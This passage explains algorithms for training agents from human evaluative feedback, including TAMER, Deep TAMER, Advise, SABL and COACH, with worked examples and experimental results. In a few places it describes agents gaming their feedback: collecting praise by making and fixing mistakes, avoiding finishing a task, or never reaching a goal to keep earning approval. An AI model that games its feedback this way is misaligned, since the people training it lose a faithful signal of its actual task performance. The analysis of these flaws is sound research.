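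In 2013 Knox and colleagues moved TAMER to a wheeled robot called Nexi, which could sense the position of a movable marker and turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Knox taught it five behaviours using two buttons on a handheld remote. In one, the robot approached the marker and stopped about two feet away, as people do in conversation. In another, it turned from side to side as if in a tantrum unless the marker was in front of it. He used the same algorithm for all five, changing only his feedback and how he moved the marker. The model predicted feedback from similar past situations, and the researchers pulled its predictions towards 0 so that a few early punishments wouldn't make Nexi give up an action completely.

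Knox, one of TAMER's designers, did all the training, so the study can't show whether other people would succeed. Most of the failed sessions failed because he was mistaken about what the robot was doing or sensing. For example, Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing an action, and when the marker left the cameras' range, the robot kept using the marker's last known position. Knox's feedback may have been right for what he saw, but the robot attached it to a different state or action. The researchers lengthened the actions and added an alarm for when the cameras lost the marker.

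### Deep TAMER

All these agents took as input a short list of features that somebody had chosen for the task. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) aimed to build an agent that could learn from the screen image. They used the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent's state was the two latest frames in greyscale, a total of 51,200 numbers.

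Deep TAMER replaced the linear model with a deep neural network in two parts. An encoder compresses two frames of the game into 100 numbers. The researchers trained it beforehand without human feedback, using frames from random play and a second network that learned to reconstruct the frames from the 100 numbers. They then froze the encoder, so the trainer's key presses were needed only to train the much smaller second part, which predicts feedback for each of the game's four actions.

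Deep TAMER also changed how the agent corrects its errors. The original algorithm adds up the agent's predictions for all the recent actions, weighted by credit, and compares the sum with the trainer's signal. Suppose three actions have credits of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, the agent predicts 4, 0 and 0 for them, and the trainer sends 1. The weighted sum is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the error is zero and the original agent changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with 1 separately, giving more weight to actions with more credit, so it would lower the 4 and raise both zeros. Warnell and colleagues thought this better matched the idea that people rate individual actions.

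Finally, a Deep TAMER agent learns from each signal many times. It stores every key press along with the frames it might refer to, and retrains on a sample of these every 10 time steps. Key presses came about every 25 steps, so over 100 steps the agent made about 4 updates from new feedback and 10 from stored feedback. The drawback is that the agent never discards stored feedback, so it keeps learning from praise that the trainer might no longer give. Knox and Stone had wanted a model that followed a trainer's changing standards.

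Nine people trained Bowling agents. Each played two games and practised training for 10 minutes, then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving it roughly a thousand feedback signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and the score of a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Deep reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training, probably because the game's own reward comes rarely.

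In Bowling, unlike in Tetris, human feedback led to better final play as well as faster learning. This suggests that the advantage of human feedback depends on how much an agent can learn from the environmental reward. Warnell and colleagues chose a game in which agents were known to learn very little from that reward, and they tested no others. The trainers' results in their two games were also easy to beat, although the professional's score was a harder test.

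Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER, and those agents learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. But they used a linear model directly on the pixels, which was very unlikely to succeed. The comparison shows that TAMER needs a better model for images, but it doesn't show how much the new error rule or the stored feedback contributed.

Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues therefore spread credit evenly over delays from about 0.2 to 4 seconds, which gives just over half of it to delays of two to four seconds. Knox and Stone's gamma curve gives those delays less than 2%. In a separate test of the delay model, agents trained by eight people with the gamma curve did worse than agents trained by nine people with the even spread.

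That result conflicts with the argument behind TAMER. Trainers were supposed to judge a throw by its likely consequences, but many waited to see the consequences. The agent could still learn with the longer window because the result came within four seconds. But at 20 frames a second, each signal applied equally to about 76 frames, most of which had nothing to do with the quality of the throw, so the agent needed many throws to tell which frames mattered. A longer window would help much less in a game like checkers, where a trainer who waited for the result would be rating every move at once.

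Later researchers extended TAMER to other signals. Li and colleagues filmed museum visitors training Mario agents with key presses, then built a model that predicted the presses from the visitors' faces. In simulation, an agent could learn from those predictions alone. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies TAMER to recorded voice feedback and uses the gamma curve to assign credit. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) combines Deep TAMER with environmental reward.

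A later system, GUIDE, trains a regression model on a person's real-time scores so that the model can keep supplying feedback after the person leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) criticises GUIDE for predicting each score in isolation, which misses how the person's standards change over a session. Pref-GUIDE instead compares scores given close together in time and learns only which behaviour the person rated higher.

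## Third view: feedback is evidence of the right action (policy shaping)

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to combine TAMER's fast start with the better final performance that agents often reach by learning from environmental reward. In their method, TAMER+RL, a person first trains a TAMER agent. A second agent then learns the same task from environmental reward with Sarsa(λ), using the first agent's feedback model, Ĥ, as advice. Only environmental reward counts towards the second agent's score.

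### Changing the reward or changing the choice

They tried eight ways for the agent to use Ĥ in Mountain Car. Four of them worked well enough for a second round of tests, which Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, ran two years later:

| Method | What the agent does with Ĥ |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ to every environmental reward and learns from the total |
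| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ to its action values, both when it chooses an action and when it learns |
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ to its action values only when it chooses an action |
| Control sharing | With probability β, takes the action that Ĥ rates highest, and otherwise chooses for itself |

The number β sets how much the trainer's opinion counts. In every method except Q augmentation, β shrinks after each episode, so the agent gradually relies more on its own experience.

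The six-cell grid shows why it matters where the agent adds Ĥ. With γ = 0.9, moving right from Start is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.729. Suppose the agent has learned these values, but the trainer wrongly prefers the detour, so Ĥ is 1 for up and 0 for right. With action biasing and β = 0.5, the agent compares 1.229 with 0.9 and moves up. If β shrinks by 2% per episode, it falls below the true gap of 0.171 after 54 episodes, and the agent switches to the short route. The stored values are still 0.9 and 0.729, so the agent has nothing to unlearn. With reward shaping, the bonus becomes part of the stored value of moving up, and the agent has to keep trying that move at the lower bonus before its estimate comes down.

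For the 2010 tests, Knox and Stone used feedback models from two of the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents earlier, a middling trainer and the best one. Action biasing earned the most reward over 500 episodes with both models, and control sharing came second. Only these two methods earned more than the best trainer's TAMER agent. Most of the successful combinations also finished at a level that Sarsa(λ) alone did not reach in 1,000 episodes.

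The least successful methods changed the features or actions available to the agent. Adding Ĥ to the agent's features made it perform worse than it did with no advice. Adding an extra action, "do what the TAMER agent would do", also made it perform worse than with no advice when the model came from the middling trainer. Another method turned Ĥ into a rating of states and had almost no effect. Knox and Stone suggested that feedback carries information mostly about which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. This fits their earlier failure to train an agent on a model that rated only states.

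They also found that the agent's starting estimates mattered. Sarsa(λ) on its own did best when it began by overestimating every action, because each result below the estimate led it to try something else. With advice, the high estimates caused a problem. The agent tried the trainer's preferred actions first and lowered its estimates of them, so the actions it hadn't tried then had higher estimates. Starting all the estimates at about −120, roughly the score of a good run, fixed this.

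In 2012 Knox and Stone added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agent, in total reward and in performance at the end of training. Reward shaping made no significant difference to Sarsa(λ), even at the best value of β. Across the two tasks, methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action, and worse the more they altered what the agent learned from each experience. Q augmentation, which does both, ranked in the middle.

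Influencing the choice of action worked better than altering the reward, although the evidence comes from two small tasks, one learning algorithm and three feedback models, one of which a researcher had trained. The result is still some evidence against the view that feedback is reward. Researchers who wanted to combine human feedback with the task's reward had usually suggested adding them, and this was the weakest of the four methods.

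In all these experiments, the person finished training before the agent began learning from environmental reward. Knox and Stone also built a version that lets the trainer step in at any time. The agent gives Ĥ more weight in regions of the state space where it was recently trained. One of the researchers trained three agents in each condition. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed Sarsa(λ) alone, though the sample was too small for statistical significance. Agents trained after 20 or 25 episodes of learning alone did better than agents trained from the start in three comparisons out of four and about equally well in the other, so late training built on what the agent already knew.

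### Advise: each signal is a vote

Action biasing uses feedback to choose actions, but it first converts each key press into an amount of reward, which someone has to set. Griffith and colleagues used 100 points per press when they tested the method. Their own algorithm, Advise, skips the conversion. It treats a press of the good or bad key as the trainer's claim that the last action was right or wrong, and the agent works out how far to believe the trainer. They called this approach policy shaping.

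*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), which tested Advise with people, argues that policy shaping also requires less of the trainer. If an agent adds up its feedback, the trainer has to punish a mistake by more than all the praise they later give for fixing it. Otherwise the agent can increase its total by making mistakes and fixing them. A trainer who only judges whether each action was right doesn't have to balance punishment against praise.

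Advise needs one number from its designer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a signal matches the truth. For each action in each state, the agent counts the positive votes, subtracts the negative votes and calls the difference Δ. The probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This follows from Bayes' rule. Before any feedback, the agent gives the action a 50% chance of being right. A positive vote has probability C if the action is right and 1 − C if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C). A negative vote divides the odds by the same amount, so one positive and one negative vote cancel out.

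With C = 0.8, each positive vote multiplies the odds by 4:

- Δ = 1: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80
- Δ = 2: 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

Five positive votes and three negative ones also give 0.94, because only the difference counts. With a less reliable trainer, C = 0.55, each positive vote multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and positive votes must outnumber negative ones by 14 to reach the same confidence. If C = 0.5, the trainer's votes are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many votes the agent receives.

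The formula allows several actions in a state to be right. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed instead that the trainer has exactly one right action in mind, so that a vote for one action counts against all the others. On the six-cell grid, with four possible moves and C = 0.8, a single vote for moving right from Start raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.57 and lowers the other three to 0.14 each. This assumption lets the agent learn more from each vote, but slows its learning about states where several actions are equally good.

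#### Combining the votes with the agent's own experience

The agent also learns from environmental reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a bell curve of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value from each curve and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives it a second set of probabilities. It then multiplies the two sets and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

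Suppose the agent at Start is choosing between right and up, and exactly one of them is correct. Based on its own experience, which has been mostly unlucky so far, the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to right and 0.7 to up. The trainer has voted once for right, and C = 0.8.

| | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own experience | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Feedback | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.14 |
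| Rescaled | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A second vote for right would raise the 0.63 to 0.87. The agent's experience can also outweigh the trainer's feedback. If the agent later gives right a probability of 0.99 from experience alone, and the trainer has mistakenly voted twice for up, the combined probability of right is still 0.86. Neither source needs a decay schedule, because the agent's own probabilities get more extreme as it learns and so count for more in the product.

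### How Advise did with simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a five-by-five Pac-Man grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and on a four-by-four version of Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road without hitting a car or landing in water. Finishing either game earned 500 points, and losing subtracted 500. One of the researchers labelled the right action in every state beforehand, and a program gave feedback based on those labels. This let them set how often the simulated trainer responded and how often it was correct.

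The experiments compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods, with 500 runs of 300 games for each method. In the table, a score of 0 means no improvement over Bayesian Q-learning without feedback, 1 is the maximum, and a negative score means feedback made performance worse.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
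| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When feedback was rare, Advise lost most of its benefit but still outperformed the other methods. A reviewer asked for results with feedback on fewer than 1% of actions, a reasonable request given that Cobot's users responded to about one action in twenty.

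When feedback was barely better than chance, Advise neither helped nor hurt, while the other methods seriously harmed performance in Pac-Man. This comparison favours Advise, because it received the true value of C, whereas the researchers had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and did not retune them. When they varied the number of points per press in action biasing, the best setting for Pac-Man at 55% accuracy was zero, which means ignoring the trainer. A designer who knew how unreliable the trainer was could have avoided the damage with either method. Advise has the advantage of using that knowledge to calculate how much influence the feedback should have, without trial and error.

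Advise also did better than the three other methods on a bigger task, a six-by-six Frogger grid with four cars and 33,360 states. It still learned faster than the agent without feedback, while the others made almost no difference. Their settings determined how fast the trainer's influence faded, and a rate that suited a task of 300 games was much too fast for one that took tens of thousands.

Action biasing clearly did best in one comparison, Pac-Man with feedback on half the actions. In the same condition, Advise learned faster when the researchers set its assumed trainer accuracy to 100% instead of the true 80%. Both results suggest that the formula gave the trainer too little weight there. This may be because Bayesian Q-learning, as Griffith and colleagues acknowledge, only approximates its uncertainty and tends to settle on an action too early. They tuned an exploration setting by hand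 to compensate, so the complete system still needed some trial and error.

### Independent errors and a known C

Advise multiplies the odds for each vote, which is correct only if the trainer's errors are independent. The simulated trainer's errors were independent because the program decided at random whether each vote would be wrong. But a person who wrongly believes that up is the best move from Start will approve of it every time. After five approving votes with C = 0.8, Advise calculates a 0.999 probability that up is right. If all five votes come from one belief that has an 80% chance of being correct, the probability should still be 0.80. Cederborg and colleagues note in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

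This weakens the claim by Griffith and colleagues that, given enough time, the trainer's votes will lead the agent to the best policy. More votes correct random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, but they make the agent more confident in a trainer's misunderstanding.

Good trainers can also contradict themselves on purpose, by raising their standards as Skinner advised. A reviewer asked how Advise would deal with this. If the trainer approves of an early step ten times and then stops, Δ stays at 10 and Advise still gives that step a probability of more than 0.999999 of being the right action. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early votes would still lead the agent to a useful part of the task, where it could learn the rest from environmental reward. That is a good answer when there is an environmental reward, but an agent that learns only from the trainer has no other signal to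 correct it. The problem is more widespread if, as MacGlashan and colleagues argue, people judge each action against how the agent has been behaving.

The other assumption is that the designer knows C. When the true value was 0.8 and the researchers set it to 0.55, the agent learned about as fast as one with no feedback. Setting it to 1 helped in these games but is risky in general, because the agent will then rule out an action after a single mistaken vote. If feedback is rare, it may wait a long time for another vote to cancel the first. Griffith and colleagues recommended the smallest overestimate possible and left estimating C during training to later work.

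### What silence means

If a trainer presses neither key, Advise learns nothing about the action, and TAMER skips its update. But a dog trainer who rewards every correct response with a treat signals a mistake by withholding one, and a trainer who only scolds signals approval by staying silent.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built an algorithm around this difference, called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, or SABL. It describes each trainer with three numbers:

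- ε is the probability that the trainer misjudges an action.
- μ⁺ is the probability that the trainer stays silent after an action they consider right.
- μ⁻ is the probability that they stay silent after an action they consider wrong.

The probability of silence is then (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was right and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong. For a trainer with ε = 0.1 who usually rewards good actions (μ⁺ = 0.1) and rarely punishes bad ones (μ⁻ = 0.9), these probabilities are 0.18 and 0.82, so silence is more than four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. If the agent is choosing among four actions and starts with no preference, one silent response lowers the probability of the action it just took from 25% to about 7%.

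For a trainer with the opposite habits, the two figures swap and silence counts as approval. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after a right or wrong action, and the agent learns nothing from it. Key presses work as they do in Advise, with C = 1 − ε. SABL counts only the last press after each action, so a trainer can correct a slip immediately. Pressing the key five times has the same effect as pressing it once, unlike in Cobot, where repeating a verb added to the reward.

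SABL can go badly wrong if the designer sets the habits incorrectly. An agent that expects a scolding trainer will take every withheld treat as praise. Loftin and colleagues therefore made a second version, I-SABL (for "inferring"), which estimates the habits during training. The agent starts with a guess at the right action in every state. It checks how often the trainer stayed silent after actions that agree with the guess and after actions that don't, and uses this to estimate what silence means. Then it scores each action again:

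score = α × (positive signals − negative signals) + β × (silent responses)

Here α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than not. β (unrelated to the β in TAMER+RL) is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. The agent takes the highest-scoring action in each state as its new guess and repeats the process until the guess stops changing. It can therefore use explicit feedback in a few states to interpret silence in all the others.

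#### How often trainers stayed silent

Loftin and colleagues had people train a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The volunteers came from a university course in game design, a computer science mailing list and two online communities of dog trainers. Another group was paid to take part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned a bonus if the dog reached 90% accuracy.

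The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether the person responded to more than half of the right actions and whether the person responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The Mechanical Turk column below totals the sessions in which the researchers varied the agent's appearance.

| Responded to most of the | Volunteers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
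| Right actions only | 125 | 59 |
| Wrong actions only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

In more than half of the volunteers' sessions, the trainer mostly gave rewards, so silence was usually a sign of disapproval. Only 11% of the paid trainers' sessions followed this pattern, and in 86% the trainer responded to most correct actions and most incorrect ones. Almost nobody relied on punishment alone. The two groups differed in both background and pay, so the totals can't show what caused the difference. Still, a designer can't choose one meaning for silence and expect it to suit every group of users.

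Loftin and colleagues also expected people to punish a dog less readily than a snake or an object, so they gave some paid trainers a robot, a snake or an arrow to train instead of a dog. Trainers gave mostly rewards in 14% of sessions with the dog and in 9% to 12% of sessions with the others, a small difference.

Loftin (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, reported that SABL and I-SABL learned the task faster from human trainers than algorithms that treat feedback as a number, and found similar results with simulated trainers. The task was easy for this approach because the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat would appear. The trainer could judge each move on its own, and the agent never had to plan. The simulated tests did include tasks with sequences of decisions, but the simulated trainers' habits were chosen by a programmer.

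### Replacing the simulated trainer with people

Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge Pac-Man's moves by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone watched the same videos, which the researchers had recorded while playing the game themselves, and Pac-Man stood still after each move to give people time to respond. The researchers then gave each person's feedback to a new agent, which played 1,000 games using Advise alongside ordinary Q-learning. They set C at 0.7 for everybody. Because all the agents eventually learned the game, the researchers compared average scores over the 1,000 games.

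The volunteers stayed silent after about 30% of the moves. At first they had no instructions about silence. Then half of them learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half learned that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They then judged the same videos again, mirrored so that the volunteers would not recognise them.

| Source of feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
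|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues expected people to do worse than the simulated trainer, but they did better. The simulated trainer followed one policy that always won and gave negative feedback on any move that departed from it, including moves that would have won in another way. The volunteers approved of several good strategies. The result reflects the simulated trainer's rigidity as much as the volunteers' skill, but it does undercut the original experiments' assumption that a trainer has only one right action in mind.

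Telling people that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful. They had been told to press the good key only when sure that Pac-Man had made the best move, so they may have given less positive feedback. Telling people that silence meant "bad" reduced the usefulness of their feedback very little. Everyone received the instructions about silence after the open-ended ones, so practice or boredom may have affected both groups, but not the comparison between them.

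The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence, using the same recorded votes. Counting silence as approval worked best on both boards. Even when the trainers had just learned that silence meant "bad", counting it as approval worked better than counting it as disapproval.

Cederborg and colleagues give a reason for caution in taking this as evidence that people who say nothing usually approve, which would contradict the habits of Loftin's volunteers. The videos showed a person whose moves were much better than random ones. When the researchers gave the agent a positive vote for every move in the videos, without consulting any trainer, it did better than with a negative vote for every move. An agent that counts silence as approval is therefore partly copying a competent player. If the videos had shown a beginner making mostly bad moves, the same rule might have done harm.

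The experiment shows that votes from ordinary people can speed up learning even when the designer only guesses at C. The test was easy in two other respects. The pauses removed any doubt about which move a vote referred to, a problem Griffith and colleagues had also set aside. People also judged recordings, so they did not see the agent improve and had no reason to raise their standards.

### Deep policy shaping

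Counting votes works on a small grid because the agent returns to the same state many times. A robot arm whose joints can be at any angle almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every state has Δ = 0 and a probability of 0.5. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) replaces the vote count with a neural network that estimates the probability that each action is right, including in states where the trainer has never voted. The training rule includes C to allow for some of the votes being mistakes. As in Advise, the agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own learning.

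Deep policy shaping was tested on a simulated arm reaching for a target, using 100 random combinations of settings, because designers can rarely tune an algorithm on human trainers. With perfect feedback, it scored 11% higher than DQN-TAMER, which also learns from both signals, and 16% higher than an agent without feedback. When 75% of the feedback was correct, the differences were not statistically significant. At 60%, deep policy shaping did about as well as the agent without feedback, while DQN-TAMER did significantly worse.

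The feedback again came from a program that made errors at random, and the researchers set C to its true value each time. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, left tests with human trainers to future work.

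## Fourth view: feedback measures improvement on current behaviour (COACH)

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people judge an action against what the agent has been doing, not by the fixed standard that TAMER, Advise and SABL assume. Under a fixed standard, the same move in the same state should earn the same feedback throughout training. In the group's experiment, however, people who watched a virtual dog take the same step tended to praise it only if the dog had done worse before. If MacGlashan and colleagues are right, feedback resembles the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

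Their algorithm is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). According to Zhang and colleagues, feedback in TAMER stands for the value of an action to an agent that then follows the trainer's ideal policy, while in COACH it stands for how much the action improves on the agent's current policy. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends an unrelated algorithm, also called COACH, that learns from corrections to the agent's actions.

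MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to give feedback of this kind. Trainers praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, and give bigger rewards for bigger improvements. They also reward an imperfect action while it is still an improvement, then punish it once the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues call this last habit "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to Advise, and "rewarding improvement" is a clearer name.

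### Praise and then blame for the same action

By definition, the advantage is larger for bigger improvements. MacGlashan and colleagues use an example with three actions to show that an imperfect action's advantage can also be positive at first and negative later. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent already behaves perfectly in every other state, so these values stay fixed. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V(s) is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. If it nearly always takes the best action, V(s) is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of about −5. The trainer therefore praises the middle action in the first case and punishes it in the second, even though their view of the task hasn't changed.

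The switch happens gradually. In this table, the agent moves from the worst action to the best and tries the middle one too rarely to affect the average:

| How often the agent takes the best action | V(s) | Feedback for the worst | Feedback for the middle | Feedback for the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| 25% | 2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
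| 100% | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Praise for the best action fades from 10 to 0 as the agent learns to take it, because there is less left to improve. Once the agent always takes the best action, the trainer has no reason to praise anything and can stop giving feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues count this as a practical benefit, because nobody has to announce that training is over. Rewarding improvement also guides the agent when it is unlikely to find the best action by chance.

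A TAMER agent could choose the wrong action when it learns from this feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* points out that the best action always has the highest advantage, so TAMER would choose correctly if all its predictions were up to date. But it updates its predictions only for the actions it takes. Suppose it learned early that the middle action earns 5 and has not tried it since. As praise for the best action fades, the agent's prediction for the best action may fall below 5, and the agent will switch to the middle action until the trainer punishes it.

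### The trainer takes the critic's place

COACH is based on the actor-critic method that trained the prosthetic arm. If the critic's estimates of state values are accurate, its error signal δ equals, on average, the advantage of the action just taken. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if the trainer's feedback already gives the advantage, the critic is unnecessary. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) puts it as "the human replaces the critic". COACH therefore has only a policy, with adjustable numbers θ that determine the probability of each action. It doesn't estimate values or predict feedback.

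The update comes from a 1999 result by Sutton and colleagues, the policy gradient theorem. It gives the direction in which to change θ so as to increase ρ, the return the agent can expect from the start of the task:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. The weight d(s) reflects how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. Each action contributes a change in θ that would make that action more likely, and actions with higher values get more weight.

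The agent can't compute this sum because it doesn't have the value of every action in every state, but it can estimate the sum from experience, one action at a time. It takes some actions more often than others, so it divides each action's contribution by π(s, a) to avoid overcounting the frequent ones.

The last step is to replace Q(s, a) with the advantage. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. If every action's value in a state goes up by the same amount, the extra pulls cancel out. Subtracting V(s) from all of them therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and what remains is the advantage. With the trainer's feedback f in its place, the update is

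θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Suppose the agent in the three-action example takes the worst action 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. V(s) is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5, so the middle action earns feedback of 3.5. Let α = 0.1, and let the policy be a softmax, which gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. After one update, the middle action's probability rises from 10% to 16%, and the worst action's falls from 80% to 72%. The best action's probability also rises slightly, to 12%, because the worst action's fell so much.

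If the trainer sends nothing, f is 0 and the policy stays the same. This suits a trainer who goes quiet because the agent is doing well, since an advantage of 0 means that the agent is performing as usual. It works much less well when the trainer shows disapproval by withholding praise. In more than half of their sessions, Loftin's volunteers mostly gave only rewards, and COACH would learn nothing when they stayed silent.

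### What the convergence result requires

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum if the average feedback for an action equals Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. A local optimum here is a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer can therefore send the advantage, the action value, or either of these plus a constant for each state. The mathematics was already standard, but MacGlashan and colleagues added the claim that people give feedback of roughly this kind.

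A person can only approximate the advantage. To calculate it exactly, the trainer would have to know the agent's action probabilities, but in practice they guess at its policy by watching what it does. The size of their feedback also has to match the size of the advantage, and a key that sends plus or minus one gives only the direction.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* finds that COACH should still converge with advantage feedback, but can settle on a poor policy if the trainer instead sends the immediate reward for each action, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. This happens because COACH ignores the discount factor, γ. In one example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH acts as if γ were 1, so it always learns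 to go left.

The same paper introduces a variant called E-COACH (episodic COACH). It multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and passes each signal back to all earlier actions in the episode. The paper proves that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent. However, the proof for right-or-wrong feedback sums approvals over an infinite number of steps. If the task ends at a goal, an agent may collect more approval by never reaching it.

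### COACH in real time

A trainer watching a robot can't judge each decision separately. MacGlashan and colleagues built a version of COACH for this case, Real-time COACH, which assumes a fixed delay of d steps and applies each key press to the action the agent took d steps earlier. On their robot, d was 6, or about 0.2 seconds, which is a typical human reaction time.

To allow for slower reactions, the agent keeps an eligibility trace, e, a running record of its recent actions in which older entries gradually fade:

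e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The s and a in the first line are the state and action from d steps ago. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. With λ = 0, the feedback affects only that action. With λ = 0.95 and a decision every 33 milliseconds, an action's share of the credit halves about every 0.45 seconds, and roughly 60% of the credit goes to actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the key press.

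The agent keeps more than one trace, and the trainer chooses between them by pressing different buttons. On the robot, the buttons for +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95. A third button sent +4 and used λ = 0.9999, so an action's weight in the trace took nearly four minutes to halve. Since no behaviour took more than two minutes to train, this button gave substantial credit to everything the robot had done in the session. The trainer could use the short trace to correct a single movement and the long one to approve of a whole sequence.

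Wang (2020), one of the designers of COACH, gives another reason for two traces. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, he reports that some people in a pilot study gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning. He adds that traces can cause this problem when the trainer sends only plus or minus one, even if each sign is correct.

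In the three-action example, if the agent takes the best action 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the advantages are +1.5, −3.5 and −8.5. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, they average 0, so when a trace passes this feedback back to an earlier action, it cancels out over time. Plain key presses of +1, −1 and −1 average +0.6. In a state where the agent takes the worst action 80% of the time, they average −0.6. With key presses, an earlier action therefore gains credit for leading to states where the agent already acts well, whether or not those states are worth reaching.

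### A simulated comparison with Q-learning and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on an eight-by-five grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge, while avoiding the six cells in between. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Task feedback:** +5 at the goal, −1 for entering a cell it should avoid, and 0 otherwise.
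- **Action feedback:** the same, plus +1 for every move that matched the best policy.
- **Improvement feedback:** the advantage, calculated from the agent's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and cut off any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
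| Action | Failed, because it avoided finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Poor for most of the training; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | Very poor for about 10 episodes, then typically close to COACH; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH was the only one that learned from all three kinds of feedback, though it needed an eligibility trace for task feedback. This matters to a designer who doesn't know which kind a trainer will give.

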